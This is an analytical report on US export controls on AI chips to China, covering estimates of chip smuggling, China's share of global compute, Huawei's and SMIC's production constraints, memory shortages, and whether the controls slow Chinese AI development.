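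Smuggling began small. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, and plausibly a few thousand, would enter China illegally in 2023. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites industry sources who said that large operations were moving H100s by early 2024. In the summer of 2024, journalists interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each of which offered evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

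In the largest prosecution, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, the American server maker, in March 2026 with smuggling AI servers to China. They say that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, and they trace $510 million of that to China in April and May 2025. The front company was reportedly OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald points out that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power, while all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred.

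Other cases are smaller. The chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, has pleaded not guilty in Singapore to running a smuggling operation. Epoch AI links about 10,000 chips to Aperia. A plea deal in the American case against Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

Selling these chips is not a crime in China, so buyers sometimes leave records of their purchases. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace purchases by universities and shipments through third countries. Baptista (2026) reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought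 two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). CNN counted at least six listed universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

The purchases that Baptista itemises add up to 20 chips, too few to indicate the national total. They are more relevant to whether the controls achieve their military aim. One institute at Northwestern Polytechnical rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow, work that needs far less than a cluster of 16,000 chips. The controls may therefore leave a weapons laboratory with enough compute even if they keep a large AI company short of it.

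Prices in these records give mixed evidence of scarcity. The university paid about $61,000 for each H200, more than twice Nvidia's reported price, which suggests that legal supply was short. But another supplier offered access to H800s for 10 yuan (about $1.40) per chip-hour, which is not expensive by American standards.

Even leading AI companies may use restricted chips inside China. Chinese financing filings cited by Grunewald indicate that Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers there. The servers' owner is a drone distributor that acquired them from a company owned by an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings.

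In May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, he said that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement of the smuggling.

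Huang still maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and never knowingly diverted chips. He said the problem lay further down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's critics and its chief executive now agree that smuggling happens, but the reports of the hearing include no figure from him for its scale.

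### Estimates of the total

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) produced the first detailed estimate of how many chips are smuggled into China. It searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for individual cards, which implied around 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, and two of them may advertise the same chips. CNAS combined the listings with press reports in a probabilistic model, which gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

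Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. On the export side, it listed the known smuggling cases, which involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible, so each chip in a known case could represent anywhere from ten smuggled chips to little more than one.

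On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. It assumed that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The median estimate through 2025 was 530,000 H100-equivalents from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

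SemiAnalysis compares the chips that factories produce with those found in data centres outside China. Its figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips in China first appeared in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026). The figure excludes chips that Nvidia designed to meet the US rules, such as the H20.

Converting gigawatts into chips requires guessing what the power figure includes. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* apparently assumes one kilowatt per chip. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.1 million of them. A B200 draws about 2 kilowatts on that basis, so 1.5 gigawatts would run 750,000, equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips, the total could be twice as high.

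| Estimate | Period | Basis | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Online listings and press reports | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | CNAS's figure for 2024, projected forward | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | Known cases and Chinese dealers | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | To November 2026 | Production compared with known installations | 1.1–1.7 million, converted from 1.5 GW | None published |

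The first three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the CNAS figure, and Epoch's count of dealers uses CNAS's assumptions. All three depend heavily on the same few newspaper investigations.

Epoch's total also depends heavily on two companies, Supermicro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000), which together account for nearly 90% of it. The Megaspeed figure covers about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in an audit in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them at other warehouses. Huang has said Nvidia "counted every one", but he told the Senate that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look in all the boxes. Without Megaspeed, the known cases would total about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

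Customs statistics provide a partly independent check. According to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would represent 64,000 chips at $400,000 per eight-chip server. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since Malaysia may have recorded goods that travelled through Hong Kong or Singapore as exports to those places.

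Nanos and colleagues found a larger mismatch with Taiwan. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports shipping to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. The mismatch therefore shows that Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence, so the case that these shipments contain AI chips depends on their high price per unit.

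If the $11 billion of suspect shipments that SemiAnalysis found for 2026 were B200 servers at $400,000 each, they would contain 220,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Adding these to Epoch's total through 2025 gives nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, close to the lower conversion of the SemiAnalysis figure. The two firms may therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

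### China's share of the world's compute

These numbers are large for a smuggling trade but small compared with American purchases. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That share includes Chinese-made chips but not smuggled or rented ones. Adding Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips would raise it to about 8%. Five American companies held more than 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total.

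Other figures are higher because they measure different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China's share at about 15% in March 2025, but it counted only large clusters that researchers could identify from public information. Those clusters held 10% to 20% of the world total. The newest estimate, from October 2026, uses customs and production data to work out where chips ended up rather than who owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's own chips.

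China's older stock of chips also shrinks quickly as a share of the world total. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, Google's chip partner, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, three times Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025.

Smuggling still matters a great deal to China, since smuggled chips would make up about a third of the country's compute if Epoch's median estimate is right. Grunewald, who also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, says smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together probably provide almost half of China's AI compute.

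### What China would have bought without controls

Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than American ones even without the controls, so a small Chinese share does not prove that the controls caused it. Any estimate of the controls' effect depends on an assumption about what share of the available chips China would have bought without them.

Google's holdings imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google's own processors, which it didn't sell to Chinese companies, account for almost 4 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* implies that there were about 2.6 million Amazon Trainium2 chips, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. Subtracting Google's, Amazon's and Chinese-made chips leaves about 14 million H100-equivalents on the open market, most of them Nvidia's.

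China legally obtained around 420,000 H100-equivalents as A800s, H800s and H20s. Adding Epoch's low, median and high estimates for smuggling gives totals of 0.71, 1.08 and 2.02 million. The table compares these totals with what China would have had if it had bought 10%, 20% or 25% of the open market.

| China's share of the open market without controls | Chips it would have had (H100-equivalents) | Shortfall if smuggling was low | Shortfall at the median | Shortfall if smuggling was high |
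|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 million | 49% | 23% | None |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 75% | 61% | 28% |
| 25% | 3.5 million | 80% | 69% | 42% |

The two higher shares correspond to Nvidia's data-centre revenue from China and other restricted countries before October 2023. They may be too high for later years, because Chinese companies were then buying ahead of further restrictions and American spending has since grown greatly. Five large technology companies made over $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by ABC News, whereas Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, over three years. Epoch AI also found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

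However, the controls may have caused the low revenue and low investment. A company that cannot get enough chips has less to sell and less reason to build data centres. Chinese buyers have been willing to pay nearly three times the normal price for the H20's computing speed and twice the normal price for an H200, which suggests that they would have bought considerably more at normal prices. A share of 10% therefore looks like a cautious assumption rather than a likely one.

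Beijing's policy also makes it harder to estimate how many foreign chips China would have bought without the American controls. Beijing is hostile to Nvidia's chips partly because the controls gave China a reason to stop depending on Nvidia. But it might have protected its own chipmakers anyway. IFP argues that Beijing is likely to create artificial demand for Huawei's chips, for example by restricting imports for critical infrastructure, so more American sales would do little to hold Huawei back. If so, China would have bought fewer foreign chips even without controls, particularly after the middle of 2025.

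The first premise holds under most of these assumptions. In the middle of the range, China has well under half the foreign chips it would have had without the controls. The premise fails only if China's share would have been low even without the controls and smuggling was near the top of Epoch's range. The controls probably had their greatest effect in 2024 and early 2025, when Chinese companies spent heavily on H20s because they could not legally buy anything faster.

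### What better enforcement could change

Stricter enforcement could have a large effect because so much of China's compute now comes from smuggling and renting. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, models what would happen if the United States blocked smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. In 2027, Chinese companies would have about half as much compute as they otherwise would, and the compute installed in the United States would be 12 times what they could use, instead of 6 times. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and it assumes stricter enforcement than the US government has achieved so far.

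BIS has few people to check where exported chips end up. As recently as 2025, it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Smugglers can also deceive inspectors who reach a data centre. According to an investigation that Allen cites, smugglers warned of a visit have copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

The Chip Security Act would require chips to report their location, and the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block some exports. Both bills have bipartisan support, according to AP. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asks whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight".

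One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. A trusted server in Singapore sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip in Johor, just across the border, can reply within a few milliseconds, but the round trip to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, takes at least 26. A smuggler could not fool the server by copying the chip's serial number, because the copy would lack the key.

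A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is in China, since a congested network can also cause delay, but it would give BIS a reason to inspect that site first. The check would be least useful for chips already in China, whose owners could keep them offline or refuse the software update. Like an inspection, the check cannot identify who is using a chip.

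## Whether China's own chips fill the gap

Chinese factories cannot make enough good chips in 2026 to make up for the loss of foreign ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s this year, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says in Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026) that the company cannot meet demand even in China. Its suppliers lack advanced machines and memory, both of which the United States and its allies restrict.

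### Printing circuits without the best machines

A chip factory prints circuits with light, and a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k, which depends on the process, is about 0.3 in practice. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, so they print lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, so they print lines about 12 nanometres wide. ASML, the only company that makes EUV machines, has never delivered one to China, because the Dutch government let its export licence lapse in 2019.

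In October 2022 the United States restricted other chipmaking tools for Chinese factories that make advanced processors and memory. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its export control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's newer DUV machines that September. Chinese factories already had older DUV machines. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors, uses them to print finer lines by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns. Each extra exposure takes machine time and increases the chance of misalignment.

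According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch expects that ratio to last until 2030. Huawei had planned a denser chip, the Ascend 910D, but analysts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Huawei Plans Three-Year Campaign to Overtake Nvidia in AI Chips* said it had not appeared because too many of the chips were defective.

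Yield falls quickly as dies get larger, because one defect can ruin a whole die. If defects are scattered at random:

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

SMIC does not publish its yields, but Epoch assumes, for illustration, that 70% of the dies for a Huawei phone chip work, each measuring 137 square millimetres. The same defect rate would leave 35% of dies working at 400 square millimetres, 18% at 665 and 12% at 800. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and this year's Ascend 950 has two of about 400. On these assumptions, the move to smaller dies doubles the usable silicon on each wafer but also makes each processor smaller.

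SMIC can probably make more dies than Huawei can turn into finished chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline forecast, Ascend chips need at most 20,000 of those monthly wafers.

The equipment controls also only lightly restrict one way to make denser chips. Huawei plans to stack two layers of circuits, and most of the machines that bond such layers need no licence. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But stacking worsens the yield problem and traps heat, and Huawei does not expect to use it in an Ascend chip before 2030.

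### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory is harder for Huawei to get than processors. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it in the months before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out this year, after which Huawei would have only smuggled and Chinese-made memory.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to make AI memory. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report from October that the company would begin making HBM3E, the type used in the H200, within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. The gap is smaller for each layer, because a stack of eight memory dies works only if every layer does. A 27% yield means each layer succeeds 85% of the time, and a 70% yield means about 96%. CXMT could therefore improve quickly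 if it fixes a few steps, but for now it needs almost three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of good stacks.

Manufacturers normally wait for better yields than that before starting production. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, attributes the early start to China's memory shortage and notes that restrictions on equipment imports hamper expansion. CXMT has money to spend, though. Its third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan, seven times the figure a year earlier, according to Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. The company attributed the growth to higher output and rising prices for ordinary memory, which is in short supply worldwide.

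Downing (2026) points out in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that, as late as 25 November, no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei was shipping chips with memory under its own brand but had not said who made the memory.

### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips, based on how many chips each source of memory could support. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects a similar number. The last column below converts the chips to H100 equivalents at Epoch's rates, about 0.5 H100s for each 950 and 0.8 for each 910C.

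| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign, smuggled | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than 40% of this computing power depends on foreign memory. Many of the 910C's processors were foreign too, since they came from dies that TSMC made for Sophgo. The 950DT figures look optimistic. Xu said in September that large-scale supply would start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and Downing's report suggests that the Chinese memory the chip needs barely exists yet. Without any 950DTs, Huawei's output this year would be about 720,000 H100-equivalents.

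In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei was aiming for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, enough for only 800,000 chips at two dies each. Those projections included dies already in stock and relied on internal guesses about yield, according to a copy of the report published by IEEE ComSoc. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* implies $8,000 a chip if Huawei sells 1.5 million, whereas Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. The difference may be because Huawei sells the simpler 950PR for much less or keeps many chips for its own data centres, but it may also be making fewer chips than Epoch thinks.

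Estimates vary more for Cambricon, a Beijing company that is Huawei's main Chinese rival. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that the bank JP Morgan expected Cambricon to get 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from SMIC in 2026, counted at the wafer stage, before packaging. Bloomberg's sources described a target of half a million, according to 3DTested's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*.

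Cambricon's accounts suggest a lower figure. *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍* (郑, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports revenue of 9.5 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) for the first nine months, double that of a year earlier. At an assumed $10,000 a chip, that would be 140,000 chips. The company also held 11.7 billion yuan of inventory, more than its revenue for the nine months, so it may have made or bought parts for many chips it has not yet delivered.

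In its model, Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI compute China produces. If so, Chinese designers together will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

How much of the gap Chinese production fills depends on how many Nvidia chips China would have bought without the controls. A tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and a fifth would be 4.6 million. Licensed H200s and suspected smuggling may bring in about 600,000 this year, which leaves a shortfall of 1.7 million or 4 million. Chinese production would cover about two-thirds of the smaller shortfall or just over a quarter of the larger one. Both shares overstate how much Chinese chips offset the controls, because Huawei would have made some Ascends anyway.

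High market shares for Chinese chipmakers don't show that they can meet demand. Xu says Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China, and Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate sales of AI servers there. But when both Washington and Beijing keep Nvidia's chips out, Huawei can gain a large share while customers still get far fewer chips than they want.

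China's AI chip output over the next two years depends mostly on memory. Epoch estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This is a strict measure because it excludes chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, which make up half of this year's units. Under much more optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than Epoch expects Nvidia to make this year.

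### Huawei's chip against Nvidia's

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR is for processing the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic. The 950DT is for training and for generating the answer. Nvidia's current chip is the B300, and its successor, Rubin, was due in the second half of 2026.

| Chip | Top speed (quadrillion operations a second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
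|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 2 at 8 bits | 80 | 3.35 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2 at 4 bits | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2 at 4 bits | 144 | 4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 at 4 bits | 288 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 at 4 bits | 288 | 22 |

Tom's Hardware places Huawei's 950PR between the H100 and the H200, while Epoch rates it at half an H100. The ratings differ partly because of how many bits are used for each number. With 8-bit numbers, the 950PR performs 1 quadrillion operations a second, half the H100's speed. It matches the H100 only if its 4-bit operations are counted as equal to the H100's 8-bit operations.

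The B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT but has only twice the memory bandwidth. Epoch estimates that the B300 costs about $40,000, so if the 950DT costs half as much, both chips offer the same bandwidth for the money. Huawei is therefore more competitive at running finished models than at training new ones. It does worse on power efficiency. A card with the 950PR draws 600 watts, according to TrendForce, which allows at most 3.3 trillion 4-bit operations a second per watt. The B300 draws about 1,400 watts and performs 9.6 trillion per watt.

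Chinese chips fall further behind Nvidia's in practice because their software is worse. Programmers have worked with Nvidia's CUDA since 2007, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer and harder to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as bug-prone and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the run still failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Xu says that training tests on the 950DT have gone well and that many Chinese models will be trained on it from next year. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei now plans to release the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, three quarters earlier than it had planned. If the 960 is twice as fast as the 950, as planned, it will match the H100's arithmetic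 speed more than four years after the H100 came out.

### More chips and more electricity

Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The Huawei system draws 3.9 times as much power, about 560 kilowatts compared with 145, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 systems built on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

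The training run that takes 16,000 H100s about 65 days would need the following, if every chip worked at the same efficiency:

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 88 | 52 |
| Chips | about 6,300 | about 20,000 |
| Power | 13 megawatts | 29 megawatts |
| Electricity over 65 days | 20 gigawatt-hours | 45 gigawatt-hours |

The extra electricity costs about $2 million at 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, which is little compared with the price of 20,000 chips. Weaker software makes the run more expensive but doesn't rule it out. The 910C's specifications suggest that it should perform about 80% as well as an H100, but DeepSeek researchers concluded that it performs only 60% as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. At 60%, the run would take about 27,000 chips and 39 megawatts, which a Chinese company with enough Ascends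 could afford.

The method fails at larger scales, first because there are not enough chips. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was planned for about 400,000 GB200s. Matching it would take 1.25 million 910Cs, nearly three times the number Epoch expects Huawei to make this year. Huawei says it is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards with its newest chips, but each card is half as powerful as an H100, so the cluster would have only about an eighth of Abilene's planned computing power.

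Adding chips also brings diminishing returns. Suppose each training step takes 1 second to calculate and 0.1 seconds to exchange results between chips, and adding chips shortens only the calculation. Four times as many chips cut the calculation to 0.25 seconds, so the whole step takes 0.35 seconds and runs 3.1 times as fast. Sixteen times as many chips make it only 6.8 times as fast. In a real cluster, the exchange often gets slower as chips are added, because messages travel further and more parts can fail.

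Huawei is trying to make up the shortfall by linking its chips with a faster network. Its Atlas 950 system will link up to 8,192 chips, each able to send a terabyte a second into the network. An Nvidia chip can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with the 71 others in its rack, but only about 100 with chips outside it. Huawei cannot guarantee a terabyte a second between every pair of chips, because distant chips share links that may be congested. Epoch considers linked systems Huawei's most competitive area, but Huawei has not published measurements of how well the largest ones perform.

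Power also limits the size of clusters. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip division, said the electricity supply to a single Chinese data-centre campus was one reason for sizing the largest clusters at around 200,000 cards.

### The objection that controls speed up substitution

Nvidia argues that the controls are creating the competitor they were supposed to hold back. In May 2025 Jensen Huang called them a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips write their software for Huawei's. Huawei then earns more, learns from demanding customers and improves its products until it can sell them abroad. Nvidia meanwhile loses revenue that would have paid for research.

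Huawei's management partly agrees. Xu said in 2025 that the controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Epoch also thinks the software part of the argument is plausible, because Chinese AI companies that are short of chips have a strong reason to help Huawei find and fix CANN's faults.

Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted to make its own chips long before 2022. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015 led to a target of making 70% of the chips it needed by 2025. A larger second round of the fund followed in 2019. Huawei launched the original Ascend 910 that year, and SMIC was already producing chips on a 7-nanometre process by 2021. On this view, selling more American chips would not have changed the policy. *SMIC’s Q3 net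 profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state media report, quotes industry observers who likewise call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls.

The dates show that Beijing had the ambition, but not that Chinese companies would have followed it. Before 2022, the fund paid for factories while Alibaba and Tencent kept buying Nvidia's chips, which were better and had better software. The controls gave Huawei customers that subsidies had not. American pressure also began before 2022, with penalties on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and the Huawei listing in 2019, so some later Chinese spending was a response to it.

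Nvidia's argument is weakest on supply. Restrictions on AI chips increase demand for Huawei's Ascends, but restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how many Huawei can make. As long as Huawei sells everything it produces, another 100,000 H200s in China would mainly add to the country's compute and take few sales from Huawei. That would change if Chinese memory became plentiful, because Huawei would then be competing for customers again. Nvidia's argument applies more strongly to a policy that restricts only chips than to one that also restricts the equipment to make them.

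### Effects on American and Chinese firms

The controls have cost American companies money but have not so far left the largest ones short of research funds. Nvidia's spending on research and development rose from $7.3 billion in the financial year ending January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, because buyers outside China took all the chips it could supply. Its $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 chips equalled about a third of that later budget. Applied Materials sold $10.1 billion of goods in China in its 2024 financial year, up from $7.2 billion the year before, as Chinese factories stocked up on machines they could still buy. Companies with less demand outside China may have fared worse.

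*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, published in 2024 by Matteo Crosignani and three co-authors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the best-known statistical study of American suppliers. It uses records of which companies supply which to compare American firms whose Chinese customers came under export controls with firms whose customers did not. The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers the controls did not cover, and showed no sign of replacing them with buyers in the United States or friendly countries. Their share prices fell about 2.5% more than expected in the 20 days around the announcement, an average loss of $857 million per firm and $130 billion in all. Their profitability, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

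These results make it hard to deny that suppliers bore a cost, but they do not settle Nvidia's case. Share prices reflect what investors expected at the time, and investors in 2019 or 2020 could not foresee the AI boom. Many of the suppliers also sold ordinary components to restricted companies such as Huawei, and there was no worldwide shortage of those components to bring in other buyers.

Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patents to measure how far US and Chinese technology had separated in each field over the first two decades of this century. In fields where inventors relied less on the other country's work, Chinese firms produced more patents but had lower productivity and market value. This is consistent with companies putting effort into reinventing what they used to buy. But the study measures separation from any cause, including China's own industrial policy, and most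 of its data come from before the AI chip controls.

The clearest evidence that export restrictions can spur substitution comes from China's 2010 restrictions on rare earth exports. Laura Alfaro and co-authors found in 2025 that innovation and exports surged afterward in the industries outside China that use rare earths. Those industries could buy whatever machines they needed to redesign their products. Chinese chipmakers have the same incentive to find substitutes, but they cannot buy EUV lithography machines.

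## Whether scarce computing power has slowed Chinese AI

Chinese developers have far fewer AI chips than their American rivals, and Chinese factories cannot yet make up the difference. The third premise is that this shortage slows Chinese developers, and the evidence on this conflicts. On most measures, the best Chinese models of 2026 are four to eight months behind the best American ones, yet the people who build them keep saying that they lack compute.

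### Training, experiments and service

AI companies use compute to run experiments before training a new model, to train the model, and to serve users. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that experiments take up most of the compute spending at AI developers. Researchers test an idea on small models first and repeat the test at larger sizes if it works, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers with little compute, also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

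Serving users can require as many chips as training, and it requires them every day. DeepSeek published figures for one day in early 2025, when its service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. This took about 1,800 H800s on average, nearly as many as the 2,048 used to train its V3 model over two months.

A company that loses chips can protect its most important training run and cut everything else. Suppose it owns 10,000 H800s, which gives it 87.6 million chip-hours a year. A run the size of V3's takes 2.8 million of those, or about 3%. With only 5,000 chips, the same run would take about 6% of its chip-hours, and the company could still finish it on time. But the compute left for experiments and users would fall by 52%.

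The shortage therefore slows the company's service, raises its prices and reduces the number of ideas it can test. Testing fewer ideas weakens later models, though the next one may not show the effect. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* makes this argument about coding agents, programs that write and test software on their own. It finds that America has a large lead in coding agents that does not appear to be closing, and names slow experiment cycles as one cause.

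### How far behind the Chinese models are

No single test covers everything an AI model can do, so researchers combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one score, using a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. In the simplest version of the method, the chance that a model solves a task is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

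A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at it half the time. Solving a hard task raises the score more than solving an easy one, and two models can be compared even if their tests only partly overlap.

Epoch AI measures the gap in months by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding the last date when the leading American model was no better. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this figure is a reasonable substitute for the Chinese lag.

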